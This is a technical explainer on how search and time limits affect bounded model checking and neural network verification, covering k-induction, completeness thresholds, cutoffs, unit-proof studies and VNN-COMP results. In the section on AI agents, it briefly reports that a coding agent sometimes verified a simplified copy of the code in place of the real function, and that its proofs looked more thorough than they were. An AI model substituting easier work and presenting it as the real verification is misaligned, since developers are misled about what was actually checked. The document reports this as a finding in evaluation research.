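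We can fix this by requiring all the states in the sequence to be different. The sequence 3, 3, 4 then no longer counts, and k = 2 succeeds again. To see why this restriction is safe, suppose some run reaches a bad state, and take a shortest such run. It never visits a state twice, since cutting out the loop would make it shorter, and only its last state is bad. If it has at most k states, the base case finds it. If it has more, its last k + 1 states are all different, with k good states before the bad one, so the step check finds it.

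Excluding repeated states makes k-induction complete for finite systems, because a long enough sequence must repeat a state. A program over whole numbers of any size can have infinitely many different unreachable states that lead to a bad one, and then there may be no k that is enough.

If the verifier treats n as any whole number, the repaired counter's unreachable states 8, 9, 10 and 11 lead to the bad state 12, but nothing leads to 8. Induction therefore succeeds at k = 5. The step check lets the proof cover runs of every length, even though the base case checks only up to n = 4. The broken counter never passes both checks, because the step check fails up to k = 12 and the base case finds the bad run from k = 13.

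The k a proof needs depends on the unreachable states as well as the reachable ones. If a chain of 1,000 unreachable states led to state 4, the proof would need k = 1,001, even though the system visits only three states. According to Clarke and colleagues, k can be as large as the completeness threshold in the worst case. Sheeran and colleagues found that most of their examples needed fairly low depths. Gurfinkel and Ivrii, in *K-Induction without Unrolling*, describe k-induction as important for hardware and software but limited to properties that a small k can establish.

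### Invariants

A better description of the reachable states can replace a large k. In the five-state system, the condition "neither 3 nor 4" is true at the start, and every step preserves it, with or without the loop at 3. The condition is therefore an inductive invariant, and one-step induction proves it. Gurfinkel and Ivrii give an algorithm that turns a successful k-induction proof into such an invariant. This makes the certificate easier to check, because validating the invariant involves only single steps.

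A loop invariant applies the same idea to a program. The earlier countdown subtracts 1 from x while x > 0 and then asserts that x is 0. The condition "x is at least 0" holds before the loop, and each pass preserves it because the body runs only when x is above 0. When the loop ends, x is not above 0, so it must be 0. This proves the assertion for every starting value, even in the version where x can be a whole number of any size and no unrolling limit is enough.

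A loop-invariant proof does not show that the loop ends, whereas a passed unwinding assertion does. A person or tool must also find a suitable invariant. When one is found, the proof can save a lot of time, as it did for Firecracker's greatest-common-divisor function.

### Arrays of any size

Diameters don't help with a program that accepts arrays of any size. Longer arrays give more states and longer runs, so both diameters are infinite. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs*, therefore define the threshold as a set of inputs instead of a number of steps. If X is the set of all inputs, a subset Q is a completeness threshold when

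(for all x in Q, P(x)) → (for all x in X, P(x)).

Here P(x) means that the program is memory safe on input x, so it never reads or writes outside the memory it may use.

Their basic example is a loop over an array a with s elements, numbered 0 to s − 1. For each i from L to s − R, it reads a[i + Z], where L, R and Z are constants. The loop does nothing unless s ≥ L + R. If it does run, the lowest position it reads is L + Z and the highest is s − R + Z, so it is safe exactly when

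L + Z ≥ 0 and s − R + Z < s.

The s cancels in the second condition, which leaves Z < R. Once the array is long enough for the loop to run, its size no longer affects safety, so checking any one size of at least L + R shows whether all such sizes are safe.

A smaller limit can miss the error. With L = 0, R = 2 and Z = 2, the loop does nothing on arrays of size 0 or 1, so a check of those two sizes passes. At size 2 it reads a[2], one place past the end, and the same error occurs at every larger size.

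Reinhard and colleagues apply this to a program that sorts an array by bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order:

```
run f                          (uses neither a nor s)
if s > B:
    repeat until sorted:
        for i from L to s - R:
            if a[i+1] < a[i], swap them
    read a[Y]
run g                          (uses neither a nor s)
```

The first step is to remove everything that doesn't change how the array size s affects memory safety. That includes f, g and the outer "repeat", which only revisits the same positions. Two places remain where the array size could matter. To expose an error in the inner loop, a check needs a size with s > B and s ≥ L + R. To expose an error in the final read, it needs an array that is too short, with s > B and s ≤ Y. For each of these two conditions, a threshold must contain a size that satisfies it, unless no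 such size exists.

The constants here are B = 1, L = 0, R = 2 and Y = 0. Any size from 2 upwards satisfies the loop condition. No size is both above 1 and at most 0, so the final read can't fail. Size 2 alone is therefore a threshold, and checking two-element arrays proves memory safety for arrays of every size. Other constants can require checking more than one size. With R = 4 and Y = 2, the check needs size 2 for the final read and some size of at least 4 for the loop.

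The result covers memory safety only. If R were 3, the loop would never touch the last element. The program would then fail to sort many arrays but still pass the memory check at every size.

Reinhard and colleagues then suppose that f and g work on a list of n elements, and that there is time to check all s and n up to 10. Since s = 2 is enough, the time saved can be used to check longer lists, perhaps up to n = 15. These figures are illustrative. The guarantee for the whole program then covers arrays of every size but only lists of at most 15 elements. If f fails on a list of 16, the check will miss it.

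Reinhard and colleagues extract thresholds from a verification condition, a formula whose truth implies that the program is correct. But a threshold for the formula may not be a threshold for the program. The formula can be stricter than the program needs, and in the extreme case it is false for every size. Size 0 then counts as a threshold for the formula, because checking size 0 already shows it to be false. But the faulty loop above runs safely at size 0 and fails at size 2, so size 0 is not a threshold for the program.

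The threshold is still valid for a tool that proves the formula itself. Someone who takes the threshold from the formula and then checks the program by other means, such as CBMC, also needs to know that the formula is exact about the effect of s. Reinhard's dissertation proves that this condition is enough. In 2024 it still listed extracting thresholds from realistic programs as future work, along with measuring the time saved on the network code of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices.

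### Any number of identical processes

Protocols raise the same problem when the number of participants can vary, as with the TLC models of three servers. A cutoff is a number c such that, for every n ≥ c, the system with n processes satisfies the requirement if and only if the system with c processes does. Checking the system with c processes therefore shows whether all larger systems satisfy the requirement. Any smaller sizes that matter need separate checks.

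One of the best-known cutoff theorems, by Emerson and Namjoshi, concerns token rings. The processes sit in a circle, all run the same finite program, and pass a single token around in one direction. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) states that the cutoff is 2 for requirements that concern each process on its own, provided that the processes take turns to move and share no outside input. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) gives further conditions: the token carries no message, every process keeps receiving it and passing it on, and the requirement does not use the "next step" operator.

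A single process interacts with the rest of the ring only by passing on the token and later getting it back, and this works the same way with one other process as with fifty. A requirement that uses "next step" could depend on how many steps the token was away, and therefore on the size of the ring.

The cutoff rises if the requirement relates processes to each other. Aminof and colleagues give a cutoff of 2k processes for a ring when the requirement is about k processes at a time. "No two processes are ever in the critical section together" is about two processes at a time, so its cutoff is a ring of four.

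Small changes to the system can remove the cutoff. If the token carries a single bit of information, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety requirement holds for rings of every size, so no rule can compute a cutoff for all such systems. The same is true of two-way rings in which processes choose the direction both when sending the token and when receiving it. Many practical protocols send messages that carry data, so a designer can't assume the ring theorem applies to them.

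Added assumptions can also invalidate a cutoff. Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov (2015), in *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness*, discuss a protocol in which a process may enter its critical section only if no other process is there. Earlier cutoffs are enough to prove that two processes never enter together, but not that every process that tries to enter eventually succeeds, because this also requires the scheduler to treat the processes fairly. Außerlechner and colleagues show that the earlier cutoffs are in general too small under fairness assumptions, and derive new ones.

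### Accepting that a limit was harmless

Before dropping a qualifier, a reader should see a reason why the limit was large enough, such as a passed unwinding assertion, a completed induction proof, an invariant, or a threshold with its derivation. An estimated threshold must err on the high side, because one that is too low can make the search miss a defect, while one that is too high only wastes time. The longest run seen in testing cannot replace a proved upper bound.

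The reason for generalizing from a bounded search also has to fit the system and the requirement. For a cutoff, this means checking each of the theorem's conditions. A passing result for a ring of two is good evidence about rings of fifty if the token carries no data and the requirement concerns single processes, but if the token carries a bit, the result covers only a ring of two.

The search must also finish. If the check runs out of time, as it initially did for the Firecracker function, it proves nothing, even with a large enough limit.

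Finally, the reader needs to know every other limit on the search, since each needs its own justification. For example, a proof that array size doesn't matter does not justify a cap on thread switches or list length.

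## How often do search limits hide real defects in software?

Most bounded checks come without a completeness threshold, an invariant or any other proof that the limit was large enough. People rely on them anyway because they expect a defective program to show its defect within a small limit. To test this expectation, some researchers put known defects back into programs and see whether a bounded check finds them. Others recheck the same programs under different limits and count how many verdicts change.

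### The small-scope hypothesis

Daniel Jackson, who designed the modelling language Alloy, called this expectation the small-scope hypothesis. As *Using Alloy to model-check visual design notations* (2008) words it, a high proportion of specification errors tends to turn up in a small scope. A scope caps the number of objects of each kind, for example at three servers and three messages, and Alloy's analyser tries every arrangement within it.

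Because the hypothesis covers a high proportion of defects but not all of them, it supports using bounded search to find defects but doesn't justify dropping the qualifier from a "safe" result. The scopes people have in mind can also be tiny. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) describes as "large" a scope with integers from −3 to 3 and arrays of at most three elements.

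Practical experience mostly supports the hypothesis. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes two projects that used Alloy to examine the specifications of SPIR-V and WGSL, two languages for programs that run on graphics processors. Alloy handled large graphs poorly, but this hardly mattered because every problem the researchers found showed up in a program of modest size. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tool that can only handle small examples can only find problems that have small examples. The projects therefore could not have found a counterexample to the hypothesis.

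Some systems have no small examples. If a design requires every team to have at least eleven players, a search limited to ten players finds no valid team, so it cannot find one with a defect. *CDDiff* (2014), which describes a tool that uses Alloy to compare software diagrams, recommends other techniques for such designs.

A well-known exception in ordinary code is a bug that Stijn de Gouw and colleagues reported in 2015 in TimSort, the algorithm Java's standard library uses to sort arrays of objects. TimSort divides an array into stretches that are already in order, records their lengths in a list, and merges neighbouring stretches to keep the list short. For large arrays, the list has room for 40 lengths. That would be enough if each length were always greater than the sum of the next two, but the code enforces this rule only near the end of the list. A few rare patterns break the rule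 further back, so the list outgrows its space and the program crashes. The smallest array they reported as crashing the Java version has 67,108,864 (2²⁶) elements.

Checking every array of up to ten elements would not run TimSort's faulty code, because the algorithm uses a simpler method for arrays of fewer than 32. A bounded model checker could not realistically unroll the loops far enough to reach the bug either. De Gouw and colleagues found it while trying to prove the algorithm correct for arrays of every size.

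### Putting 89 known defects back

In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) measured how often search limits hide memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array, in four operating systems for small devices: FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT. They picked 89 defects from a public vulnerability database and put each one back into the code, usually by removing the check that had fixed it.

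They then looked for the defects with "unit proofs", short test set-ups that each run CBMC on one function and the functions it calls, with arbitrary inputs and simple stand-ins for the rest of the system. One researcher put the defects in, and others wrote 73 unit proofs, knowing only which functions to check and that each had a defect. Knowing that there was a defect to find may have made them more persistent.

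The writers started with a limit of 1 for every loop and raised it only if some lines of code were still not reached. A proof counted as finished when it ran to the end, covered every reachable line, and left no memory error unexplained.

| Outcome | Defects |
|---|---|
| Found by the finished proof | 66 |
| Found after raising a loop limit | 4 |
| Found after allowing longer strings | 1 |
| Found after including another source file | 3 |
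| Missed because CBMC ran out of memory | 10 |
| Missed for other reasons | 5 |

The finished proofs found 74% of the defects, and wider limits added another 9%. The five defects in the last row were missed for reasons such as a library function that CBMC does not support. The proofs also exposed 19 previously unknown defects. None of these were in FreeRTOS, whose developers had already verified the functions in question.

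### Why full coverage was not enough

Five of the eight defects in the middle rows needed a higher loop limit or longer strings. Four of these involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer, and the fifth involved another loop over such a buffer. The proofs had already covered every line of these loops. The made-up loop below shows why that did not help.

```
char name[16];
i = 0;
while (input[i] != 0) {
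    name[i] = input[i];
    i++;
}
```

A single pass through the loop executes every line, so a coverage report shows 100%. CBMC's check that name[i] lies inside the buffer passes because i is 0. The error comes on the 17th pass, when i is 16, so the search reaches it only if the loop limit is at least 17. Line coverage can't show whether the search got that far because it records only whether each line has run.

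An unwinding assertion would have failed here, because longer strings need more loop iterations than the limit allows. Amusuo and colleagues did not require an unwinding assertion to pass before they considered a proof finished. Even that requirement might have missed one of the string defects, which needed a 32-character string to trigger it when the default maximum was 20. If no input is longer than 20 characters, a loop limit of about 21 lets the assertion pass even though the analysis never reaches the defect.

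In the finished proofs, a limit of only 2 or 3 was enough for 58 of the 92 loops that needed their own limit. Loops over linked lists and over data of variable length never needed more than 3. All 21 loops that copied, measured or compared strings or blocks of memory needed more than 3, and one needed 65. These are the limits required for coverage, and finding a defect can take a higher one. The figures still suggest that a sensible limit depends on what the loop does, and that a single limit for a whole program will often be too low for its string handling.

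### When memory runs out

CBMC ran out of memory on ten of the defects, on a server with 188 GB. In four of those cases, this happened before the researchers had put the defect back into the code. Three of the four involved a standard function for moving blocks of memory, and the check finished once the researchers removed that function. When CBMC ran out of memory it returned no verdict, so nobody would have mistaken the result for "safe".

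The other six are more troubling because each defect showed up only if the proof included another source file, and including that file used up the memory. The smaller proof without that file had apparently finished with no errors. A developer who stopped there, as the method's conditions allow, would have had a passing proof of a defective function.

Search limits explain 18 of the 23 initial misses, or 20% of the 89 defects. In 14 of the 18, the proof seems to have finished without reporting the defect. The limit on loops or string length was too low in five of those 14. In the other nine, the proof left out a file it needed, so a reader who asks only about the loop limit would overlook the more common problem.

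The true rate could be higher because the study included only known defects, most of them found without a model checker. Defects that need very long runs or unusual inputs are less likely to be in a public database. The study also covers only embedded systems, and Amusuo and colleagues do not claim that its results extend to other software.

### Passing proofs that check very little

In 2020, FreeRTOS engineers wrote unit proofs for eight of the functions in the study. These proofs included more files and had higher loop limits than the new ones, but covered less of the code. The proof for the function that processes incoming TCP packets covered only 10.76%, because a mistaken assumption fixed the packet length at an invalid value. The proof for the function that reads DNS replies covered 5.75%, which Amusuo and colleagues attribute to a similar problem.

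The assumption, rather than a search limit, caused the low coverage in the TCP proof. The function presumably rejects a packet of invalid length early on, so the search would not have reached more code with a higher loop limit. The coverage report would have revealed the mistake if anyone had looked at it. Low coverage is a good reason to distrust a passing proof, though full coverage alone does not make a proof reliable.

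A larger sample also contains more faulty assumptions than insufficient loop limits. Kolyakov and colleagues ran 1,948 set-ups to completion with unwinding assertions switched on, and only two failed such an assertion. No set-up violated any other property. Low loop limits were therefore almost always enough for the inputs the set-ups allowed. A low failure count is to be expected, because projects tend to repair proofs that fail. Also, 63% of the set-ups restrict their inputs, which can shorten the loops.

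By contrast, 35 set-ups contained an error in the property or in the assumptions about inputs. In one, from the Rust library x86_64, an assumption meant to separate two situations instead ruled out every input, so the proof passed without checking anything. Kolyakov and colleagues also examined 124 set-ups that covered less than half of the code they could reach. In 63 of them, coverage was low because a fixed input or configuration left other paths unexplored.

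### FormAI: the same programs under different limits

The second way to measure the effect of a limit is to change it and count the verdicts that change. Two datasets of C programs written by language models allow this comparison. For the first, *The FormAI Dataset* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 112,000 small programs, and ESBMC checked them with a loop limit of 1 and a time limit of 30 seconds. ESBMC found a vulnerability in 57,389 (54%) of the 106,139 programs it could examine. The rest passed or got a verdict of unknown.

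The dataset labeled passing programs "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k", but users had to look up the command in the paper to learn that k was 1. The paper proposes using the dataset to train machine-learning models to detect vulnerabilities. Anyone who shortened the label to "not vulnerable" for that purpose would have trained a model on some wrong labels.

The follow-up paper, *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024), criticises this set-up. It describes a limit of 1 as one iteration of each loop, and explains that if a violation first occurs at depth 2, a check at depth 1 reports success, "giving a false impression".

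The 2023 command neither requests unwinding assertions nor switches them off. If ESBMC inserted them by default, as it does now, almost any program with a loop should have failed at a limit of 1. Yet according to the 2024 paper, such programs passed, and neither paper lists a failed unwinding assertion among its types of vulnerability. It is unclear whether the version of ESBMC used in 2023 behaved differently or the researchers did not count these failures.

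### What changes when the limit goes up

Before labelling the second dataset, Tihanyi and colleagues tried 23 combinations of settings on 1,000 randomly chosen programs. The following table shows twelve of those combinations. Each row leaves out the 13 to 21 programs that caused an error in the tool.

| Loop limit | Time limit | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 487 | 323 | 177 |
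| 2 | 1 s | 404 | 205 | 377 |
| 10 | 1 s | 224 | 79 | 684 |
| none, with k-induction | 1 s | 474 | 336 | 177 |
| 1 | 100 s | 536 | 421 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 s | 496 | 393 | 96 |
| 3 | 100 s | 478 | 350 | 158 |
| none, with k-induction | 100 s | 486 | 468 | 33 |
| 1 | 1,000 s | 538 | 428 | 21 |
| 2 | 1,000 s | 505 | 407 | 70 |
| 3 | 1,000 s | 495 | 390 | 94 |
| none, with k-induction | 300 s | 471 | 491 | 25 |

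At 100 seconds, replacing the loop limit of 1 with k-induction and no limit reduces the number of programs labelled safe by 50 and increases the number labelled unsafe by 47. The number labelled unknown hardly changes. This suggests that about one in eleven of the programs labelled safe at limit 1 had a defect that a deeper search could find. The estimate is rough because the table gives only totals, not which programs changed label.

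Raising the limit to 2 or 3 reduces the number of programs reported safe, as one would hope, but also the number reported unsafe. At 100 seconds, ESBMC finds 71 fewer defective programs with a limit of 3 than with a limit of 1. The higher limit produces a larger formula, so the solver runs out of time more often, and programs that would have failed quickly at limit 1 are reported as unknown. With a limit of 10 and only one second, two-thirds of all programs are reported as unknown.

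The settings without a fixed limit avoid much of this problem by starting with a shallow search and going deeper in steps, so they find the easy defects before the formula grows. Induction seems to have contributed little, since at 30 seconds k-induction and a plain search that raises its limit step by step gave identical totals: 494 safe, 448 unsafe and 45 unknown.

A deeper search can find more violations while labelling fewer programs unsafe. With 1,000 seconds, ESBMC found 1,638 violations at limit 2 and 1,529 at limit 1, even though it labelled fewer programs unsafe at limit 2. The deeper search evidently found more violations in the programs it finished.

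With k-induction and no loop limit, the number of programs labelled "safe" falls from 500 to 471 when the time limit rises from 10 to 300 seconds, so at least 29 programs lost the label. This is odd, because a "safe" label that rests on a proof for runs of every length should not change when the tool gets more time. The paper does not discuss the drop. It reports that the FormAI programs exposed 17 bugs in ESBMC, including faults in its k-induction, but does not connect them with these results. Some of the "safe" labels may therefore have been wrong even without a loop limit.

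### The full second dataset

Tihanyi and colleagues produced the final labels using k-induction with no depth limit and allowed 500 seconds per program. After they removed near-duplicates, the dataset had 310,531 programs written by nine models. ESBMC labelled 62.07% of them unsafe, 8.27% safe and 26.99% unknown, and the remaining 2.67% caused errors.

Several changes besides the deeper search could have contributed to the rise from 54% unsafe to 62%. The second dataset includes programs by eight other models, the time limit went from 30 to 500 seconds, and the new command also checks for memory that a program never releases. That check probably made little difference, since such errors account for about 3% of violations in both datasets. For GPT-3.5-turbo alone, the share of unsafe programs rose to 65%, but the time limit and the selection of programs still differ. The test on 1,000 programs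 is better evidence because it applied different limits to the same code.

The results of that test do not match the full dataset, however. With the final command, 416 of the 1,000 programs were safe and 519 unsafe. If the sample was random, a similar share of the full dataset should be safe, but the actual share is about a fifth as large. Chance cannot explain such a large gap, and the paper does not explain it. Running 192 checks at once on a shared machine might have produced more unknowns in the full dataset, but it would not have raised the share of unsafe programs.

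All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't measure the security of code that AI writes now. The effect of the search limits matters more here, and it would arise for any collection of programs with loops.

### Limits chosen by AI agents

Language models have since begun to write bounded proofs as well as programs. *HarnessLLM* (2026) describes a method that turns existing tests for Rust code into set-ups for Kani and returns compiler errors to the model until the set-up compiles. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), an agent infers what each function should do, and a bounded model checker tests whether the function does it for all inputs up to a limit. AI-assisted set-ups are still a small share of those that projects maintain. Kolyakov and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in only three of their 24 projects, affecting about 5% of the set-ups, though some AI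 use may have left no trace.

*AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the study of 89 defects, gives the most detailed account of how an AI system chooses its limits. The system, also called AutoSOUP, automates the writing of unit proofs for C. It too starts with a limit of 1 for every loop and raises it where code remains unreached. To handle loops like the string copy above, a language model then looks at each loop that CBMC could not unwind completely and judges whether more passes could cause a memory error nearby. If so, it uses details such as the size of the buffer to estimate how many passes that would take.

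The paper's example of this difficulty is a loop that writes n + 1 records into an array with room for ten. When n is 10, the eleventh pass writes past the end. A low loop limit hides the error, and so does a stand-in function that only returns values of n below 10. A proof can find the error only if the limit is high enough and the stand-in is realistic.

AutoSOUP accepts a higher limit only if the check still finishes within its time budget, which was 30 minutes in the experiments. Otherwise it keeps the lower limit and reports the higher one, so readers can at least see where the proof may be incomplete. But the model's estimate is not a completeness threshold, so a passing proof can still miss a defect.

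AutoSOUP's proofs exposed 66.7% of the known vulnerabilities they were tested on in Zephyr, RIOT and Contiki-NG. Proofs that people wrote in 2025 exposed 74%, but the two studies used different sets of defects.

The alternatives did worse, partly because of their limits. Seeker, an existing verifier, allows 20 iterations for every loop. It timed out on 23 of 57 functions and stopped with an error on another 12. OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent running the model gpt-5.3-codex, received the goal and the criteria for a good proof but no method for choosing limits. Only 31.6% of its proofs compiled and checked the intended function. For many of the others, the agent had trouble compiling or verifying the real code, sometimes because it first set the loop limits too high, so it wrote a simpler copy to verify instead.

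Even Codex's valid proofs looked more thorough than they were. On average, CBMC reported 465 of 468 properties as verified in Codex's proofs, compared with 370 of 382 for the version of AutoSOUP that examines one file at a time. But Codex's proofs covered an average of only 58 lines of code, while AutoSOUP's covered 109. CBMC counts a property as verified if it finds no violation, even when the proof never reaches the relevant code.

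## What does "verified robust" mean when a neural network verifier has a time limit?

Neural network verifiers are mostly limited by time rather than depth, because a typical image classifier has no loops to unroll but can have far too many cases to check. A verifier that runs out of time normally returns "unknown", which doesn't affect its other verdicts. If it proves an image robust in 90 seconds, that proof is just as valid under a 100-second limit as it would be with no limit. The limit matters when someone adds up the verdicts, for example to compare two networks by the share of images certified.

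### Robustness around one input

A change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice can make a classifier change its answer. Local robustness rules this out near one given input. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, define it through the scores that a classifier computes for each class before it answers with the highest. Let x₀ be an input whose correct class is y, let fᵢ(x) be the score of class i, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any single number in the input. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ if

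for all x within ε of x₀ in every number, f_y(x) − fᵢ(x) > 0 for every other class i.

The smallest of these differences is the margin. A counterexample is an allowed input whose margin is zero or less.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. An ε of 2/255 means that each number can change by at most 2. That allows up to 5³⁰⁷² images around each photograph, a number with more than 2,100 digits, so no tool can try them one by one.

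The property being verified sets ε, the largest input change considered, and if ε is small, even a complete proof can guarantee almost nothing. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these verifiers, includes a benchmark in which a robot's camera moves slightly. In their report on the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues say the movements it covers can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

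### Bounding a network by hand

Most verifiers begin with an attack, which quickly searches for a counterexample by following the slope of the margin downhill. If the attack fails, they try to prove that no counterexample exists. They use bound propagation, which starts from the range of each input number and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. If the range for the margin lies entirely above zero, the network is robust at that input.

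A network with one input x and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. With x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, x ranges from −1 to 1. Both neurons use the common ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, 2x - 1)
margin = 0.6 - a + b
```

Neuron a lies between 0 and 1. The input to neuron b lies between −3 and 1, so b also lies between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. That bound is below zero, so it doesn't prove robustness, but it doesn't provide a counterexample either. A margin of −0.4 would need a = 1 and b = 0, but a is 1 only when x is 1, and then b is 1 as well. The bound is loose because it treats a and b as independent, although both depend on the same x.

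Linear bound propagation keeps some of this information by using straight lines in x as bounds. Between −1 and 1, a never rises above (x + 1)/2, and b never falls below (2x − 1)/4. Putting these into the margin gives

margin ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + (2x − 1)/4 = −0.15.

This is better than −0.4 but still below zero. The line under b could have had a different slope, but this one is the best given the line above a. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, tunes its bounds by gradient ascent on graphics processors, which lets it handle networks with millions of parameters.

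### Splitting into cases

A ReLU neuron complicates verification only when its input could be either positive or negative. Once the sign is fixed, the neuron either passes its input on or outputs 0, and when this is true of every neuron, the margin is a linear function of the network's input. So the verifier splits the problem into cases, according to whether each uncertain input is positive or negative.

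| Case | Values of x | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| both neurons off | −1 to 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| a on, b off | 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 − x | 0.1 |
| both neurons on | 0.5 to 1 | x − 0.4 | 0.1 |
| a off, b on | none | | |

The last case can't occur, since a is off only when x ≤ 0 and b is on only when x ≥ 0.5. The margin never drops below 0.1, so the network is robust.

Suppose time runs out after the first two cases. The verifier has covered three-quarters of the input range and must return "unknown". A second network that adds only a quarter of b to the margin has the same margin in those two cases, but at x = 1 its margin is 0.6 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.15, which is a counterexample. The unfinished search would give the same result for both networks. The verifier could correctly return "robust for x up to 0.5", but the competition gives no points for that. With thousands of inputs, the settled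 cases would also be hard to describe usefully.

Two neurons have four on/off patterns, and 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier usually has to check only a tiny fraction of them individually, because good bounds settle enormous numbers of patterns at once. Still, no method is likely to be fast on every network. One VNN-COMP benchmark translates logical formulas into networks so that finding a counterexample means solving the formula. A verifier that was always fast would therefore also be a fast solver for a class of problems known to be very hard.

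The number of patterns is finite, so this kind of splitting is complete for ReLU networks given enough time. The developers of NeVer2, another verifier, point out in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, that a timeout or a cap on the number of splits makes their complete algorithm incomplete.

### Time limits in VNN-COMP 2026

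Each competition instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which the benchmark's proposer chooses. A correct "safe" or "unsafe" earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" scores 0. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. The rules allow each benchmark at most six hours in total, although Ladner and colleagues list two regular benchmarks with 11.5 and 15 hours.

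Unlike in SV-COMP, nobody knows the correct answer to most instances beforehand. The organisers accept a "safe" result unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false "safe" earns full points if no other tool finds one.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Of the other 209 instances, it gave no answer on 208 and lost points on one.

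The 94% depends heavily on the choice of instances. Almost a third of them come from one benchmark, which has 1,080 properties of small text classifiers and a limit of 20 seconds each. α,β-CROWN solved them all, and without that benchmark its share drops to 91%. Five image benchmarks account for 190 of the 209 unsolved instances. Benchmark proposers also adjust the difficulty on purpose. For one benchmark, the team behind α,β-CROWN removed all the images that a basic method could verify. The 94% therefore measures how well the tool handles this collection and doesn't estimate how often networks are robust.

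Some of the limits would once have been hopeless. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks, with 300 neurons each, that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked ten properties of these networks, the runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition uses 186 combinations of network and property and gives each one 116 seconds, which fits them all into six hours. Three tools solved every one, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. (These properties concern single pieces of advice. Guarantees about whole flights need more, as a later section explains.)

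Under the same 116-second limit, a newer tool, n2v, was left with 118 of the 186. Whether a time limit does harm depends at least as much on the tool as on the network.

Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, came close to the time limit on another benchmark, which has 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It proved all 18, but three of the proofs took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, it would have reported those three as unknown.

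### Certified accuracy and timeouts

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves locally robust. It excludes images with a counterexample and images on which the verifier times out. Since some of the timed-out images may be robust, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that are both correctly classified and robust. It can rise on a faster computer, with no change to the network, because the verifier can finish more proofs within the time limit.

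For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark based on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Before choosing the instances, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet, in the last two rows, is another set of small photographs, with 200 classes. The final column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

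| Images and ε | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Certified | Timed out | Possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
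| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The true share of robust images lies in the range in the last column. The bottom of the range is the certified share, and the top is what the share would be if every image that timed out were robust. Misclassified images don't widen the range, because each one is already a counterexample and needs no search.

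The first two rows do not settle whether the standard or the wide network is more robust. The standard network looks better by almost six percentage points, but its whole range lies within the wide network's range. The wide network could be ahead by as much as 8.57 points or behind by as much as 12.34.

The standard network's lead looks even weaker in the raw counts. It classifies 8,354 of the 10,000 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 6,604 of them robust and timed out on 658, which leaves 1,092 with counterexamples, assuming that no run ended any other way. The wide network classifies 8,537 correctly, of which 6,028 were proved robust and 1,433 timed out, which leaves 1,076. The wide network therefore has more correct images and slightly fewer counterexamples, so its lower certified accuracy comes entirely from its extra timeouts. If the same fraction of timeouts were robust for both networks,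 the wide one would have more robust images once that fraction exceeded 74%.

Nobody knows the fraction, and it may well differ between the two networks. Someone who needs proofs today should still prefer the standard network, which has 576 more certified images. But we can't conclude from these numbers that widening the network made it less robust.

The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, though barely at 8/255. The wide network could be ahead at 8/255 only if at least 90 of its 132 timed-out inputs were robust and very few of the standard network's 134 were. On TinyImageNet, the wide network has higher certified accuracy, but the standard network's 236 timed-out inputs could reverse that order.

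A little evidence from the competition suggests that timeouts include images that are not robust, as well as robust ones that the tool was too slow to prove. Kaulen's benchmark takes ten properties from each network, three of which had timed out at 1,000 seconds. The published results seem to list each network's properties in order of difficulty. If they do, the competing tools found counterexamples for three of the 18 timed-out properties, two of them in under five seconds, and proved none. The other 15 are still open.

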